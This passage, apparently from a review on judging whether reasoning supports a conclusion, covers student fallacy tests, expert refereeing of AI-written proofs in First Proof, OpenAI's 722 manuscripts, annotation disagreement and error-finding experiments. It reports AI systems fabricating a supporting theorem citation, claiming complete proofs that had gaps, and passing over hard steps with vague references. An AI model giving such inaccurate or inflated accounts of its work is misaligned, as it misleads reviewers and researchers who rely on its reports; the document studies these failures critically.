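| Circular | 26% | 19% | 42% | 29% |
| Formal fallacy | 11% | 39% | 29% | 26% |
| Irrelevant | 24% | 20% | 30% | 25% |
| Overgeneralisation | 13% | 26% | 18% | 19% |

The average student scored about 5 out of 18. Scores were lowest, on average, for overgeneralisations, but each row covers only three arguments, and scores within a row can vary widely, as with formal fallacies, where they range from 11% to 39%. The topic and wording of an argument may therefore matter as much as the kind of flaw.

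Students scored zero if they thought a circular argument was good, but also if they rejected it because they disagreed with its conclusion. A zero therefore doesn't show that a student was fooled, so the scores are not hit rates and can't be used to calculate d′. Having to give a reason probably also lowered the scores on good arguments, since it can be hard to explain in half a sentence why nothing is wrong.

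The test also gave students 15 arguments, each cut into five statements in random order, and asked them to label each statement as the claim, support for the claim, or a rebuttal that limits it. Students earned two points for labelling all five statements correctly and one point for four. They earned about 26% of the available points, ranging from 51% on the easiest argument to 4% on the hardest. The random order removed a clue that readers normally have, because a claim usually comes first or last in an argument. Even so, readers need to find the conclusion before they can judge whether it follows. Berkle and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which about a quarter of university students could not correctly recall the claim of an argument they had just rated.

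Studying a subject didn't seem to help students judge arguments about it. The researchers had expected future teachers to do better on teaching and business students on economics, but found no such pattern. This is weak evidence, because there were only 56 business students and technical terms were explained in most of the arguments. But an earlier experiment they cite had a similar result. Students who were taught only the subject learned it but got no better at arguing, while students who also had lessons in argumentation improved at both. Ghasemi and colleagues likewise found that an intensive lesson in logic taught students to reject pseudo-valid arguments.

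A circular argument such as "C, so C" is deductively valid because it has no counterexample, but it gives anyone who doubts C no reason to believe it. A reviewer who asks only whether the answer follows from the justification would have to pass it. Berkle and colleagues found that students' results made more sense if recognising circular and irrelevant arguments was partly a different ability from recognising formal fallacies and overgeneralisations. Their explanation is that circular and irrelevant arguments are valid but weak, while the other two kinds are invalid and weak. But their own example of an irrelevant argument isn't valid, since England could teach logic early even if digital change had made no difference. This makes their explanation doubtful, though there may well be two abilities.

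The word "cogent" also doesn't distinguish an argument that guarantees its conclusion from one that only makes it probable. All the good arguments in the test gave strong but inconclusive support, so a student could have earned the point for calling one cogent while believing that it proved its conclusion.

### Examples and gaps

One way a reader can wrongly accept a mathematical argument is to treat examples as proof. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39. Someone might conclude from these 40 examples that it always gives a prime, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A reader can be cautious here without knowing any number theory, as long as they know that examples leave other cases open.

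Readers can also miss a gap in a text that is deductive in form, such as this argument: "Suppose 4 divides n². Since n² is n times n, 4 must divide one of the two factors. Both factors are n, so 4 divides n." It contains no examples and claims to cover every whole number. But the conclusion is false, because 4 divides 36, which is 6², and does not divide 6. A prime number that divides a product must divide one of the factors, but 4 isn't prime. Replacing 4 with 3 throughout would make the text a correct proof.

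Someone who accepts the argument about 4 has missed a fact about division, but may still know that a proof has to rule out every counterexample. A lesson in logic might stop people accepting the 40 primes as proof, but it wouldn't help with the argument about 4, because a reader has to know or work out when the rule about factors holds.

The overgeneralisations in the student test are more like the example of the 40 primes, but accepting one of them is a milder mistake. A claim about what seminars do for students only has to be probable, so evidence from a few students gives it some support. The test included nothing like the argument about 4. Mathematicians look for gaps like the one in that argument when they referee proofs, and AI systems now produce many proofs for them to referee.

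### The first attempts, in February 2026

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own research. The eleven mathematicians had solved all ten but had not published the solutions, so no AI system could have found them online. They posted the answers in encrypted form and invited anyone to try the questions with an AI system before they released the answers on 13 February. They set no grading scheme, explaining that a question can have several correct proofs and that only a human expert could assess them.

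As a result, the first verdicts were informal, and some did not last. Scientific American reported that experts were questioning several credible-looking solutions almost as soon as the answers came out. OpenAI posted its own attempts on 14 February. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that the company thought five were probably correct, but also that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, put the number at six, including problem 2. Both counts relied on feedback from experts the article does not name. Other mathematicians then found possible holes in at least one of the six.

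According to The Sociable, the First Proof team had also tried two publicly available systems, GPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think. These confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two proofs survived expert review. Since all ten had a confident tone, reviewers could not use tone to tell good proofs from bad ones.

### Thirty referees and 39 proofs

The organisers ran a second round with much stricter rules. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave ten new problems to four AI systems. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were harnesses built by academic teams. A harness is a program that calls a model many times and combines or checks its output. One harness failed on one problem for technical reasons, which left 39 solutions of up to 12 pages each.

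Thirty mathematicians, three for each problem, met at Harvard for two days in June to grade the solutions. Each solution was labelled with a random animal name to hide which system had written it. At least two referees read each one and judged whether it was essentially flawless, needed minor or major revisions, or should be rejected. Editors then read the reports and gave each solution a single verdict.

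The referees judged five solutions essentially flawless, asked for minor revisions to 12 and major revisions to 3, and rejected 19. By their standard, a reader who accepted every proof would have been wrong more often than right. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a solution in the top two categories.

That standard is slightly looser than deductive validity. When a proof contained a real error or gap, the editors told referees to ask whether a mathematician in the field could certainly repair it, without anyone needing to check the repair. If so, the proof needed only minor revisions, and Abouzaid and colleagues count it as a pass. A referee who passes such a proof is judging that someone could supply what is missing, much like a reader who fills in a missing premise, except that the referee must be sure the addition is true.

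Some of the rejected proofs had flaws that a quick check could reveal. One attempt at a geometry problem stated two inequalities on its first page. A referee noticed that enlarging the shapes by a factor c multiplies the left sides by c⁴ and the right sides by c⁵. Doubling every length, for example, multiplies the left sides by 16 and the right sides by 32. The referee could therefore tell, without using the rest of the proof, that neither inequality holds at every size. In another case, the referees constructed a counterexample to a key lemma (an intermediate result).

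Other flaws were hidden in citations. On the same geometry problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro deduced the answer in a few easy steps from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem. The paper contained no such theorem, and the invented one was essentially the statement to be proved. All three referees noticed. The deduction itself was valid, so someone who checked only whether the conclusion followed from the theorem would have found nothing wrong.

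ChatGPT 5.5 Pro made a subtler mistake on a problem about random processes. It claimed a complete proof, and it correctly proved that a certain kind of distribution exists. But to show that there is only one, it cited a theorem as if it held everywhere, when the theorem holds only "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions that are negligible in total. ChatGPT had called this step the key point of its solution. All three referees recommended rejection, and Abouzaid and colleagues comment that the error "would be subtle for a non-expert to isolate."

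These mistakes were gaps in deductive texts, not examples treated as proof, and the referees found them because they knew the field and its literature. Specialist training therefore clearly helps, but the grading can't show how much, because nobody gave the same solutions to students or to mathematicians from other fields, and the referees could also consult colleagues and compare the solutions with human ones.

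### Detail in the wrong places

The referees repeatedly found that AI systems wrote out the routine parts of a proof in detail and passed quickly over the hardest step. They might justify a crucial claim by "standard arguments", or cite papers that did not contain it. One solution to a problem about matroids (structures that generalise independence in geometry) was clear and readable, but in place of its main argument it had one vague paragraph citing important but irrelevant works.

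A reviewer who samples a few steps of a proof could easily miss a flaw. Suppose a proof has 40 steps, 39 of them routine and correct, and the flaw is in the hard one. A reviewer who checks ten steps at random has only a 25% chance of checking the flawed step. A reviewer who first identifies the hard step and reads it carefully can do better in less time. But this requires enough knowledge to recognise the hard step, which may be the shortest one on the page.

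The quality of the writing was not a reliable sign of the quality of the proof either. A solution to a problem about lattices was essentially flawless, but one referee found it "quite difficult to check line-by-line" because its technical arguments were so tangled. A solution in topology used "admissible" throughout without defining it. The referees worked out what it must mean, and with that meaning the proof was correct.

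Some solutions included a statement that they were incomplete, which made a referee's job much easier. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's flawed proof about random processes had no such statement. Another system's solution to an algebra problem began with a statement that it was partial, but the rest mostly read as if it were complete.

### Where the referees disagreed

Mathematicians who agree that a proof is correct can still judge it differently. In the second batch, two referees thought the technical argument in a computability theory solution was correct, but one found the solution essentially flawless while the other wanted minor revisions because some statements were hard to understand. One referee of another solution, about paper Möbius bands (strips joined into a loop with a twist), noted that a step was unclear. On closer study, the step followed immediately from a formula in some linear algebra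 textbooks.

The most revealing dispute was over another solution to the matroid problem, which relied on a statement presented as a known fact with two citations. One cited work proved only a special case, and the other was irrelevant. The referees spent a long time on the statement, thought it was probably true, and had ideas for proving it. But they agreed that a proof would take substantial work, so the solution had a major gap. They disagreed only about whether this called for major revisions or rejection, and the editors chose rejection.

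These referees believed the missing statement was probably true, but still did not accept an argument that assumed it. People in the reasoning experiments often confused whether a statement is true with whether an argument supports it. The referees disagreed about how much repair a proof may need before it stops counting as a proof. A referee of a solution about von Neumann algebras (an area of mathematics connected with quantum theory) likewise placed it between major revisions and rejection.

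The editors' written summaries describe no solution that one referee passed and another rejected as false. This is encouraging, but the conditions favoured agreement. The referees were in the same building and could ask one another to clarify the mathematics. They could also compare the AI-written solutions with a human one, and they knew whether the statement in question was true. One system twice tried to prove a false statement, and anyone who knows a statement is false can reject its proof without finding the error. Mathematicians who read a proof of an open problem on their own don't know the answer in advance.

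A third round in October 2026 tested five systems on ten new problems, with another thirty reviewers. First Proof (2026) reports that the best system, a harness called ProofCouncil, solved nine of the ten problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, used on its own, solved seven. Every solution from a system built on Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download, contained major errors.

In First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), reviewers scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, and the paper reports the average score for each. This improves on the earlier grading, which put a correct proof with missing citations in the same category as one that needed a mathematical repair. The scores can differ widely, and reviewers judged only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions to have adequate citations.

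In *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct if its average score was at least 0.5. An average can hide disagreement between referees. If one gave a proof 1 and another gave it 0, the proof would average 0.5 and count as correct.

Declining a problem scored zero and a wrong answer could score less, so systems had a reason to admit failure. Siege, a system from Anthropic, declined five problems and submitted solutions to the other five, three of which were correct. Five solutions are too few to show much, but two were wrong even though Siege had chosen which ones to submit, so a reviewer still has to check the answers a cautious system gives.

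The same paper reports a test of another AI system on the ten problems, in which a second language model compared the system's results with the published answers. The paper notes that this grading compares statements and does not review proofs. Such a grader would pass a correct answer with a worthless argument, which a referee is there to catch.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written largely by an unreleased model. They covered 372 groups of related results, many of them on previously unsolved problems. The manuscripts were a much harder test for readers than First Proof, because readers had no human solutions to compare them with and no journal had refereed them.

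OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. The cause was a sign error (a plus in place of a minus, or the reverse), according to *‘Give this paper a good review’*, Retraction Watch's round-up of news about flawed papers. A wrong sign can invalidate a proof. For example, if x and y are real numbers and x² + y² = 0, both must be 0, but x² − y² = 0 also holds when both are 5. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. Someone who read only one of those two and trusted the construction could have checked everything else in it without finding the error.

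OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. The changes included repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and one updated citation, so not all fixed mathematical errors. *The Conversation* reported that some of the corrected flaws had invalidated a manuscript's conclusions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

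It isn't clear who found the sign error. Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit by OpenAI. If outsiders found the error within a day, publication exposed something that OpenAI's own checks had missed. If OpenAI found it, the company was still checking manuscripts after publishing them, and the quick withdrawal is weak evidence of how fast other readers find mistakes.

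About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) noted four days after the release that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. His main concern was the majority that had no Lean proof, for which readers had only the text.

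The number of manuscripts was an obstacle. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty in his area, number theory. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a formal verification. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the list of summaries overwhelming, at about 40 pages. In First Proof's second batch, thirty referees took two days to grade 39 short solutions. At that rate, they would need more than five weeks to read 722 manuscripts, even if each were only 12 pages long and all thirty referees knew every field.

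Poor writing makes the shortage of readers worse. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. That is a sensible way to use limited time, but readers who do this will also delete some correct proofs, since some correct solutions in the second batch were hard to read. Reviewers also can't judge whether a proof's reasons support its conclusion until they can follow it. Melissa Lee, a professor at Monash University, described a colleague who could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

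An independent group of mathematicians that OpenAI had consulted about the release did not endorse the results either, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. Sutherland wanted the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Reviewers could then see whether the model usually says "I could not prove this" when it fails or writes a convincing but false proof. They would have more reason to trust it in the first case, but they can't tell which it does from the published successes alone.

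### A true result with a wrong claim about it

Some corrections concern whether a result is new, not whether its proof works. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, objected straight away. "Open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed.

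Weil deleted the post, and the researchers admitted their mistake. The false premise was about what other people had already done, so Bloom didn't need to find a flaw in any proof. The episode is therefore evidence that people who accept an impressive conclusion may not check a simple premise, even when they work in the field, rather than an example of an AI-written proof that failed.

### Errors that nobody found

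These cases include only the errors that someone noticed. OpenAI withdrew or revised 17 of the 722 manuscripts (about 2.4%) within a day, but this is not an error rate, because some of the revisions were minor and nobody has reported how many manuscripts anyone had read closely by then. The true rate could be much higher. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he suspected readers would find more errors.

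First Proof gives a firmer basis, since at least two experts read every solution. But its pass rates still depend on referees' verdicts, and the five "essentially flawless" proofs could contain mistakes that all their readers missed. If each of three referees independently had a one in five chance of missing a particular flaw, all three would miss it only one time in 125. But referees may well miss the same flaws. If all three trust the same citation without looking it up, they are no more likely to catch an error in it than one referee would be.

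The overlap between two referees' reports can give a rough estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose Anna finds ten errors in a set of proofs, Ben finds eight, and six are on both lists. Ben found six of Anna's ten, which suggests that he finds about 60% of errors. The eight he found would then be about 60% of the total, so the total would be about 13. Together they found 12, so they probably missed one or two. This calculation assumes that they worked independently and that every error was equally easy to find. Both are more likely to miss subtle errors, so the true total is probably higher.

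A more direct method would be to mix correct proofs with proofs containing planted errors, as psychologists do with short arguments, and measure the referees' hit and false-alarm rates. In First Proof's second batch, the referees graded only what the AI systems had written. Its published reports can show where experts agree, but not how often they are all wrong or how often good proofs fail to convince them.

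## Annotation data: how far readers agree that a conclusion follows

Agreement among readers can't prove that they are right, as the First Proof referees showed, but disagreement shows that whether an answer passes depends partly on who reviews it. If two careful people use the same definition of "follows" and one accepts a step that the other rejects, either one of them has made a mistake or they have understood the words differently.

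Much of the data on how far readers agree that a conclusion follows comes from annotation, in which people label texts so that researchers can train or test language systems. In natural language inference, an annotator reads a premise and a possible conclusion and decides whether the conclusion follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither.

The percentage of labels on which two annotators agree can mislead, for much the same reason that plain accuracy can. Two people who each label 90% of pairs "follows" at random will agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

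κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators with these habits agree on 90% of pairs, κ is 0.08 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.44. If each used the label for only half the pairs, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 90% agreement would give a κ of 0.80. Even a κ of 1 means only that annotators agree with one another, and they can all be wrong, as when every student accepts the same pseudo-valid argument.

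### Two meanings of "follows"

Researchers have disagreed about how to define "follows" for annotators. The computer scientist Ido Dagan and his colleagues proposed an informal definition for a series of competitions that began in the mid-2000s. Under their definition, a text entails a conclusion if a person reading it, using ordinary knowledge of language and the world, would typically infer that the conclusion is most likely true.

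*Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) describes a dispute over how to define the task. In *Local Textual Inference*, Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch (2005) argued for a more precise definition that would limit how much world knowledge counts and separate strict entailment from implicature, which is what a speaker suggests without stating it. Christopher Manning replied in 2006 that the task should feel natural to untrained annotators, and that language systems should model the inferences people make in practice, including implicatures. Most later datasets followed Manning's approach.

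A sentence pair from *Defining Textual Entailment* (2018), by Korman, Mack and colleagues, shows how the two definitions differ. The premise is "Most of the passengers in the crash last year survived", and the conclusion is "Some of the passengers died in the crash." Under strict entailment, the conclusion doesn't follow, because if every passenger survived, the premise is true and the conclusion is false. But a typical reader would infer that some died, because a writer who knew that everyone had survived would have said so. An annotator using Dagan's definition should therefore label the pair "follows", and one using the strict definition should not, so the two can disagree without either having reasoned badly.

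Korman and colleagues propose a third definition, under which a conclusion follows if typical readers would be justified in inferring the conclusion itself, not just that it is probable. The table applies all three definitions to some of their examples.

| Premise and conclusion | Strict entailment | A reader would infer it is likely | A reader would be justified in inferring it |
|---|---|---|---|
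| Most passengers survived, so some died | No | Yes | Yes |
| There are Algerians in Paris, so there are Algerians in France | No | Yes | Yes |
| John entered a million-ticket raffle, so he lost | No | Yes | No |
| The axioms of a theory, so a theorem that is very hard to prove | Yes | No | No |

The pair about Paris fails the strict test because Paris could have belonged to another country. An annotator who treats geography as an unstated premise would call the inference valid, so Zaenen and colleagues wanted a rule about world knowledge.

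Under the third definition, a very high probability is not enough for the raffle conclusion to follow, just as it is not enough for the lottery conclusion in theories of default reasoning. Like default support, the definition is also non-monotonic. For example, "The tree was happy" supports the conclusion that the tree was happy until the author adds "But not really." However, the definition gives the same label to the pair about the passengers and to "Three dogs are on the pavement, so more than one dog is there", which has no counterexample. Even an annotator who applies the definition perfectly will therefore not separate "must follow" from "normally follows".

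Korman and colleagues point out that each line of a long proof may be an easy inference from the lines before it, although no ordinary reader could get from the axioms to the theorem unaided. So if annotators label a step of an AI's reasoning "follows" when a reader would infer it, every step may get the label even though the whole chain would not. This problem does not arise if "follows" means strict entailment, which carries over from the steps to the whole chain.

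Korman and colleagues also make their definition relative to a group of readers. "Phil Rudd is from Tauranga" supports "Phil Rudd is from New Zealand" for people who know where Tauranga is, and most people outside New Zealand don't. On this view, two reviewers with different knowledge can disagree about the same justification and both be correct.

### Fifty raters for each pair

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski wanted to know whether disagreement between annotators is just noise. They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets and showed each pair to 50 people recruited online. The raters moved a slider to show how likely the conclusion was if the premise was true. One end meant definitely true, the other definitely false, and the middle meant the premise left the question open. After removing unreliable raters and unusable pairs, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

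If people differ only through carelessness or small variations in judgment, their ratings for a pair should form a single bell curve. If they understand the pair in different ways, the ratings may form two or more clusters. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted a single bell curve and a curve allowing several clusters to most of the ratings for each pair, then checked which better predicted ten ratings they had set aside. This guards against finding clusters that exist only by chance in the sample.

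Most pairs had one cluster of ratings, but for about 20% of all pairs, a second cluster accounted for more than a fifth of the weight. Some of these splits were about the meaning of a word, such as whether swatting something is necessarily forceful. Collecting more ratings for such pairs measures the split more accurately but doesn't remove it.

The 20% figure may be too low, because the researchers had already removed 14 raters whose answers consistently failed to match other people's. But they also deliberately kept the instructions brief, in the spirit of Manning's approach. The result therefore shows how untrained readers differ when they use their own judgment, not how much careful readers would differ if given the same strict definition.

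Raters can also agree with one another and still disagree with experts. Ratings varied least for pairs from RTE2, a dataset that researchers in the field had labelled, although the differences between datasets were small. Yet when Pavlick and Kwiatkowski converted the slider positions into labels, the majority label matched the experts' label for only 69% of those pairs. (Some of the mismatch may come from the conversion, which simply cut the slider into equal parts.)

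In a separate test, raters disagreed more when they had more context, even though it should have left them fewer details to fill in for themselves. Raters saw a pair of words, a pair of sentences, or a whole paragraph followed by a sentence. The variance of the ratings, a measure of how spread out they are, was 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. For example, raters mostly agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking. After reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, some thought the text ruled picnicking out, while a smaller group thought it left the question open.

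Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggest that people with little context fall back on the same conventional interpretation, while a paragraph gives them more to interpret differently. But longer texts are more tiring, and tired raters give more scattered answers. Raters' tendency to split into clusters increased from words to sentences but not detectably from sentences to paragraphs, so tiredness could explain the higher variance for paragraphs. Reviewers may still agree less about a long justification than about a short one.

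### Replacing yes or no with a number

The slider is one of several attempts to replace "follows" and "doesn't follow" with degrees. An earlier dataset, JOCI, one of the five that Pavlick and Kwiatkowski used, has a five-point scale from "impossible" to "very likely". This scale records more than a yes or no, but guaranteed conclusions and highly probable ones both get the top label.

The slider has the same problem, even though its end point means "definitely true". The instructions' example of a rating at that end is inferring that a woman is outside because she is on a beach with her feet in the water. Some artificial beaches are indoors, so she could be inside. Under the instructions, raters should move the slider to the end when they can be very confident, which doesn't require a guarantee.

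A number can also mean either one reader's degree of certainty or the share of readers who accept the conclusion. If half the raters put the slider at "definitely true" and half at "definitely false", the average is in the middle, just as it would be if everyone had said that the premise leaves the question open. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) treats disagreement as an intrinsic property of a population, to be studied across a large group of people. Knowing that 70% of readers accept a step helps a reviewer judge the step's wording and difficulty, but it doesn't mean that the premises make the conclusion 70% probable.

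A majority vote among readers also doesn't settle whether a conclusion follows. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes an attempt to collect labels for sentences like "she began the book", where the reader has to supply a verb such as "reading" or "writing". It attributes the disagreements to the difficulty of imagining a different scenario. Someone who thinks only of reading will accept a conclusion that someone who also thinks of writing will reject. Readers are again searching for a counterexample, and a single genuine one shows that the conclusion doesn't follow, however many readers miss it.

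A minority can also be right to accept an inference. Annotators for *X-PARADE* (2023) compared paragraphs in different languages and marked which information in one was the same as in the other, new, or possible to infer from it. Some found a way to infer information that others had marked as new. The dataset therefore lets researchers treat information as inferable if any annotator marked it that way, since that annotator had a reason to infer it. This makes sense for collecting possible inferences, but it would be a poor rule for accepting AI answers, because one overgenerous reader could get any conclusion accepted.

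Some disagreements disappear once people know which meaning to judge. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) proposes that language systems detect ambiguity and write out the possible readings before deciding what follows from each. This could help with the branch reason for the Java function, where "absolute value" has both a Java sense and a mathematical one. Two programmers who read the term differently would appear to disagree about the argument when they are judging different premises. But separating the readings wouldn't resolve a disagreement caused by a counterexample that only one of them has noticed.

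### A rubric for explanations

These datasets mostly contain single sentences. In *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues present CUBE, a set of about 26,000 explanations that people and six language models wrote for their answers to multiple-choice questions. The questions tested common sense, recognising fallacies, reading comprehension and grading essays. A rubric, or scoring guide, sorts each explanation into one of three types:

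- A commentary states a choice and gives a reason for it.
- A justification also gives evidence for the reason.
- An argument adds emotional language or qualifiers, which include hedges such as "presumably" and emphatic words such as "undeniably".

Evaluators then judge whether the explanation is a good example of its type by checking qualities such as grammar, word choice, conciseness and coherence. Evidence must be plausible, meaning consistent with human reasoning and general knowledge.

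The rubric has no category for "must follow" or "probably follows". Each of the three reasons for the Java function could pass as a good justification, since each gives an answer and supports it with plausible evidence. If the system wrote that the function "presumably" never returns a negative number, the hedge would change the explanation from a justification to an argument, which Galvan-Sosa and colleagues associate with persuasion. "Undeniably" would have the same effect, although it expresses certainty instead of doubt. Words that should show a reviewer how strong the support is therefore count as signs that the writer wants to persuade.

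Galvan-Sosa and colleagues acknowledge that the rubric doesn't explicitly assess the quality of the reasoning, and that an explanation can score badly because of how it is written. The rubric marks an explanation down for sentences that aren't needed to understand the answer, and this lack of conciseness was the main fault in the models' explanations. The rubric might count a sentence that rules out an exception as unnecessary, even if the conclusion depends on it.

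Two human evaluators agreed closely when they used the rubric, scoring 0.86 for the type of explanation and 0.878 for the more detailed judgments. The researchers designed this agreement measure for nested categories, so the scores aren't comparable with values of κ. Most explanations were justifications, and the researchers noted that language models' tendency to assign this label could inflate agreement scores. Even perfect agreement would show only that people can apply the rubric consistently, not that they agree on how strongly the evidence supports the answer.

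The questions about fallacies come closer to that. Annotators read a flawed statement and chose which of seven fallacies it contained, such as a faulty generalisation or a circular claim. The human annotators chose correctly 69% of the time, and so did the models on average. There were only four human annotators, and some statements fitted more than one fallacy. The annotators also knew that every statement was flawed, so their scores can't show how often they would have noticed a flaw or rejected a good argument.

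### "Statins reduce the risk"

Readers may also disagree about how much a premise claims, before they consider what follows from it. "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events" doesn't specify whether it means all, most or some patients. Linguists call such a sentence a generic. Suppose an AI system adds that a patient takes statins and concludes that the drug has reduced this patient's risk. The argument is valid if the generic means "in every patient". If the generic allows exceptions, as "birds fly" does, the argument gives only default support, which something unusual about the patient could defeat.

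Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, compared how broadly laypeople, experts and language models interpret such sentences. They recruited 192 laypeople with at most an undergraduate degree and 240 experts with graduate or professional degrees. They also collected 50 sets of responses each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. The participants and both models rated 18 research conclusions from psychology and medicine, including the one about statins. Each conclusion appeared as a generic ("reduce"), in the past tense ("reduced") or with a hedge ("might reduce" or "the study suggests that"), depending on the version of the survey.

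Readers rated how widely each conclusion applied on a five-point scale, from "only to the people studied" to "all people". Across all groups, past-tense conclusions scored 0.36 points lower than generics, and hedged ones 0.30 lower. Readers also rated how credible the conclusion was. The table shows how far each group's ratings of generics differed from laypeople's.

| Group | How widely it applies | Credibility |
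|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| Other scientists | −0.23 (not significant) | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Other experts | +0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

Psychologists and biomedical researchers read the generics more narrowly than laypeople did, and both models read them more broadly. Peters and colleagues suggest that the narrower readings came from knowledge of the field rather than advanced education in general, because the other scientists and experts didn't differ significantly from laypeople. This is weak evidence, since both of those groups were smaller than Peters and colleagues had planned. The estimate for other scientists is compatible with no difference from laypeople or with a difference as large as the psychologists'.

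The ratings don't show that anyone took a generic to mean "all". Peters and colleagues point out that they also don't separate what a sentence means from what the reader believes. A psychologist may have given a low rating because she knew that a finding applied only to some people, even though she understood the sentence the same way a layperson did. Raters also didn't have to decide whether a further conclusion followed. But a doctor and a patient who took the same premise to cover different groups of people could disagree about the conclusion even if both reasoned perfectly.

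The participants also chose the best wording for a statistically significant finding about a treatment. Of the humans, 64% preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and only 6% chose the generic "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time, often because that wording was confident and direct, while DeepSeek usually preferred "suggests", like the humans. Newer models may choose differently, and a model's survey choice may not match how it writes justifications. But Peters and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models summarising scientific texts replaced qualified claims with generics. When that happens, a reviewer who reads only the summary can't tell whether the original finding was about all patients or only the ones in the study.

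## Experiments with AI explanations

Most of the annotators judged pairs of short texts. A more direct test would ask reviewers to sort AI justifications already known to guarantee the answer, make it probable or give it default support. Researchers could then calculate a separate d′ for each pair of kinds.

Between 2023 and 2026, four groups of researchers published experiments in which participants looked for errors in an AI's reasoning, rated whether a headline was true, classified a picture or a review, or decided whether the answer to a maths problem was right. These experiments don't directly test whether people can tell how strongly an AI's reasons support its answer. That support can affect participants' judgments in all of these tasks, but so can the truth of the premises and what the participants already know.

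### Finding errors in moral reasoning

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, gave each of 800 people in the United States one AI explanation to judge. Each person saw a picture, a sentence describing a social situation, a chain of thought, and a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. They said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

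GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, wrote the original chains. The researchers told it to describe only what it could see or read, to make each step follow logically from the previous one, and not to skip any critical step. Another model and two human annotators then checked that the chains were clean, meaning free of three kinds of error. The researchers made each flawed chain by changing one sentence in a clean one.

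Suppose a clean chain says that a man is taking a suitcase off a train, that the suitcase belongs to another passenger, and that he is therefore acting wrongly. The flawed versions might look like this:

- An omission leaves out a step that the verdict depends on, here that the suitcase belongs to someone else.
- A contradiction makes one sentence conflict with another, for example by later calling the suitcase the man's own.
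- An invention (the researchers call it a hallucination) adds a plausible detail that is in neither the picture nor the text, such as the other passenger shouting at him.

The table shows the percentage of participants who reported an error. A verdict counts as correct if it matches the scenario's label in the original test set. These labels record what annotators agreed on rather than an independent moral truth.

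| Chain | All verdicts | Correct verdict | Incorrect verdict | Pooled d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4% | 27% | |
| Omission | 39.4% | 31% | 48% | about 0.75 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% | about 1.5 |
| Invention | 66.3% | 51% | 78% | about 1.4 |

The d′ values, which are not in the paper, come from treating reports of errors in clean chains as false alarms. For omissions, d′ = z(0.394) − z(0.155) = −0.27 + 1.02 ≈ 0.75. Each participant judged only one chain, so these values describe the group, not individuals. Pooling people with different thresholds usually makes d′ a little too low.

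Of the three errors, only an omission leaves premises that are true and consistent but don't support the verdict well enough. An invention is a false premise, and an argument with a false premise can still be valid. A contradiction means that the premises can't all be true, and any argument with contradictory premises is deductively valid by definition, because no case makes all its premises true and its conclusion false. The figure for omissions is therefore the most relevant to judging support, and it is only about half as large as the other two.

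Even that figure may mislead. Park and colleagues suggest that some participants may have thought the missing step too obvious to mention. Someone who sees a sleeping passenger beside the suitcase may assume it is hers and find nothing wrong with the argument, as people do with most everyday reasoning. The participants who reported no error may include some who overlooked the gap and others who filled it correctly. The difference matters for reviewers because omissions were also the most common error in unedited chains from six AI models.

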